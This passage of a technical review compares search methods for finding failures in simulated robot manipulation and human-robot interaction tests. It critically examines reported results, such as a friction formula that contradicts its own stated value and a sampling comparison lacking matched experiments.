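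Humeniuk, Reid and colleagues also found that the genetic algorithm's failing tests were significantly more varied. They measured variety by averaging each failing test's distance to the failing test least like it. Adding more failures can increase this distance for an existing test but never reduce it, so the measure tends to favour the method that finds more failures. The two methods did not differ significantly in the variety of ways the robot failed.

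After retraining on the failures and near-failures from either method, the robots passed more than 98% of those same tests, even though random sampling had found fewer of them. This pass rate doesn't measure the new base failure rate, because the networks had just trained on images from those tests. Each simulation took about 280 seconds for the suction robot, so a search of 220 tests took roughly 17 hours, and the genetic algorithm's own computing time added little to that.

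### A better failure model from fewer failures

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) reports that a sampler can improve a tester's understanding of where failures occur while finding fewer of them. The result comes from a simulated Franka arm that picks up objects and puts them down. The arm's controller follows a script, so this isn't evidence about a learned policy. The eight parameters include the object's mass, size and friction, the noise in the arm's joints and the number of obstacles.

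Kim first ran 10,000 tests sampled from a Latin hypercube. Kim then divided each continuous parameter's range into ten bins, found the bins where between 30% and 70% of tests passed, and ran another 10,000 tests within the ranges those bins span. This second stage used no GP or margin.

| Stage | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin hypercube | 10,000 | 6,668 | 67% |
| Near the boundary | 10,000 | 3,615 | 36% |

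The boundary stage found about half as many failures as the evenly spread tests. When two-thirds of ordinary tests fail, a sampler that aims for a 50% chance of failure will usually find fewer failures.

It was meant to improve a logistic regression, which adds up weighted parameters and converts the total into a probability of failure. Kim scores the model by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failing test a higher risk than a randomly chosen passing one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The model scored 0.754 with the first stage alone and 0.780 with both.

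As with estimating a failure rate, more failures don't necessarily help. Another thousand tests of objects too slippery to grip would teach the model nothing, whereas an engineer can turn the boundary into an operating limit. Kim's formula for the friction at which half the attempts succeed, for an object of mass m in kilograms, is:

μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

It gives 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object. For a 1 kg object, Kim's text gives 0.62, but the formula gives 0.82. This error is large enough to matter to anyone using the result as a limit.

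The comparison between sampling methods is weaker than it looks. Kim's discussion has a section headed as a comparison with random search and Bayesian optimization, but it contains no BO run. It compares three ways of spending 20,000 tests, and only the two-stage figure of 0.780 comes from an experiment of that size:

- The figure for 20,000 evenly spread tests, 0.754, is the same as the score of the model fitted to the first 10,000. Kim lists no evenly spread experiment with 20,000 tests on the Franka arm.
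- The figure for 20,000 boundary tests, 0.760, is an estimate, as Kim states.

The comparison is therefore between a model with 20,000 tests and one with half as many. The two scores also appear to come from different sets of tests, since Kim describes 0.780 as the score on the combined data. Mixing two groups with different failure rates makes ranking easier. A model given only the stage each test came from would score about 0.65 on the combined data, so some of the 0.026 improvement may come from the mixing. Kim could address both problems by fitting one model to 20,000 evenly spread tests and another to the two-stage tests, then scoring both on the same new random sample.

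The second stage's pass rate is also hard to explain. Kim ran 30% of the tests in that stage with friction below 0.3 and mass of at least 0.5 kg. By Kim's formula, at most 31% of those should pass. The reported overall pass rate of 64% would then require about 78% of the remaining tests to pass, but Kim found that only 0.35% of first-stage conditions had a pass rate of 70% or more.

### Robots that work with people

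When a robot shares a task with a person, the tester has to simulate the person too, and the cause of a failure often matters more than the number of failures. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) covers two such tasks, one where a person and the robot jointly control an arm and another where they work in the same space. A surrogate model predicts what both will do, so the tester doesn't have to simulate every candidate scenario.

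The search is a quality diversity method. It sorts tests into cells by chosen features and tries to find a bad outcome in every cell, so repeats of the same failure fill only one cell. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) gives one example of a feature, the highest probability the robot assigned to a goal other than the person's real one. A high value suggests that the robot failed because it misread the person, while a low value suggests that it understood the person correctly but still acted badly.

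The method first searches for bad outcomes using only the surrogate network, by following its gradients. It then simulates the promising candidates, adds the results to the training data, and repeats the search. In one scenario it found, the simulated person reached for an object too quickly for the robot to work out the goal, and the robot moved towards the same object.

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the surrogate makes it efficient to generate varied and difficult scenarios, and they reproduced failures with real people and robots. This supports using a surrogate to cover many kinds of failure, but it doesn't establish a gain over random sampling in failures found per simulation. To measure that, a tester would need to give random sampling the same number of simulations and the same cells to fill.

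### Policies that nearly always fail

General-purpose manipulation policies can fail so often that a search has little advantage over random sampling. Kim ran seven VLA models on 68 industrial pick-and-place scenarios, and all seven failed every time. At a 100% failure rate, the 1/p ceiling is 1, so no search can find a failure in fewer trials than random sampling.

The table compares the published failure rates. The VLA results come from fixed sets of scenarios rather than uniform samples, so their ceilings are only approximate.

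| System | Failure rate | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seven VLA models, Kim's 68 scenarios | 100% | 1.0 |
| UR3e arm, scripted controller | 90% | 1.1 |
| Franka arm, scripted controller | 67% | 1.5 |
| Box packing, suction gripper | 49% | 2.1 |
| UR5e arm, scripted controller | 26% | 3.9 |
| Box packing, two-finger gripper | 2.5% | 41 |
| GR00T N1.6 (a VLA model), LIBERO scenarios | 2.35% | 43 |

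GR00T N1.6, made by NVIDIA, appears in both the first and last rows. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, it passed 97.65% of LIBERO's tests but none of Kim's 68. Kim attributes the gap to differences between the two simulators in rendering, physics and objects.

A fault in the setup could produce the same result. Kim argues that the test system works because a scripted controller passed all 68 scenarios. But that controller doesn't need camera images, so its success doesn't show that the VLA models received usable ones. Kim also suspects that one model kept colliding because its commands were on the wrong scale. When every policy fails every test, including those with ordinary lighting and a centred object, the first thing to check is the connection between policy and simulator.

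There is other evidence that small changes can make these policies fail. Kim cites LIBERO-PRO, a study in which models that passed over 90% of the standard tests passed almost none when the researchers changed details such as object positions or the wording of instructions. Parashar and colleagues (2026) mention an average success rate of 20% for RT-1-X in the proxy. If that covers all the proxy tests, and the target is at least as hard, the gain on the grasping task can't exceed 1.25. The figure may instead mean that one in five of the failures they found was a success in the proxy, in which case it doesn't give the base failure rate.

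*Eva-VLA* (2025) uses continuous optimization to search for a VLA model's worst case, varying object positions, lighting, and regions of the scene designed to confuse the policy. Because the optimizer looks for the most damaging variation, the resulting failure rate isn't p. Measuring the gain over random sampling would require running the same number of simulations with variations drawn at random from the same ranges.

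The failure rate depends partly on the parameter ranges the tester chooses. A scripted controller on Kim's Franka arm passed all 68 scenarios but failed two-thirds of the tests over wider parameter ranges. Narrowing the ranges to conditions the policy usually handles makes failures rarer and gives a surrogate more room to improve on random sampling. If a policy fails 80% of the time, the tester may learn more by searching for the conditions in which it succeeds. A perfect search could find five times as many successes as random sampling.
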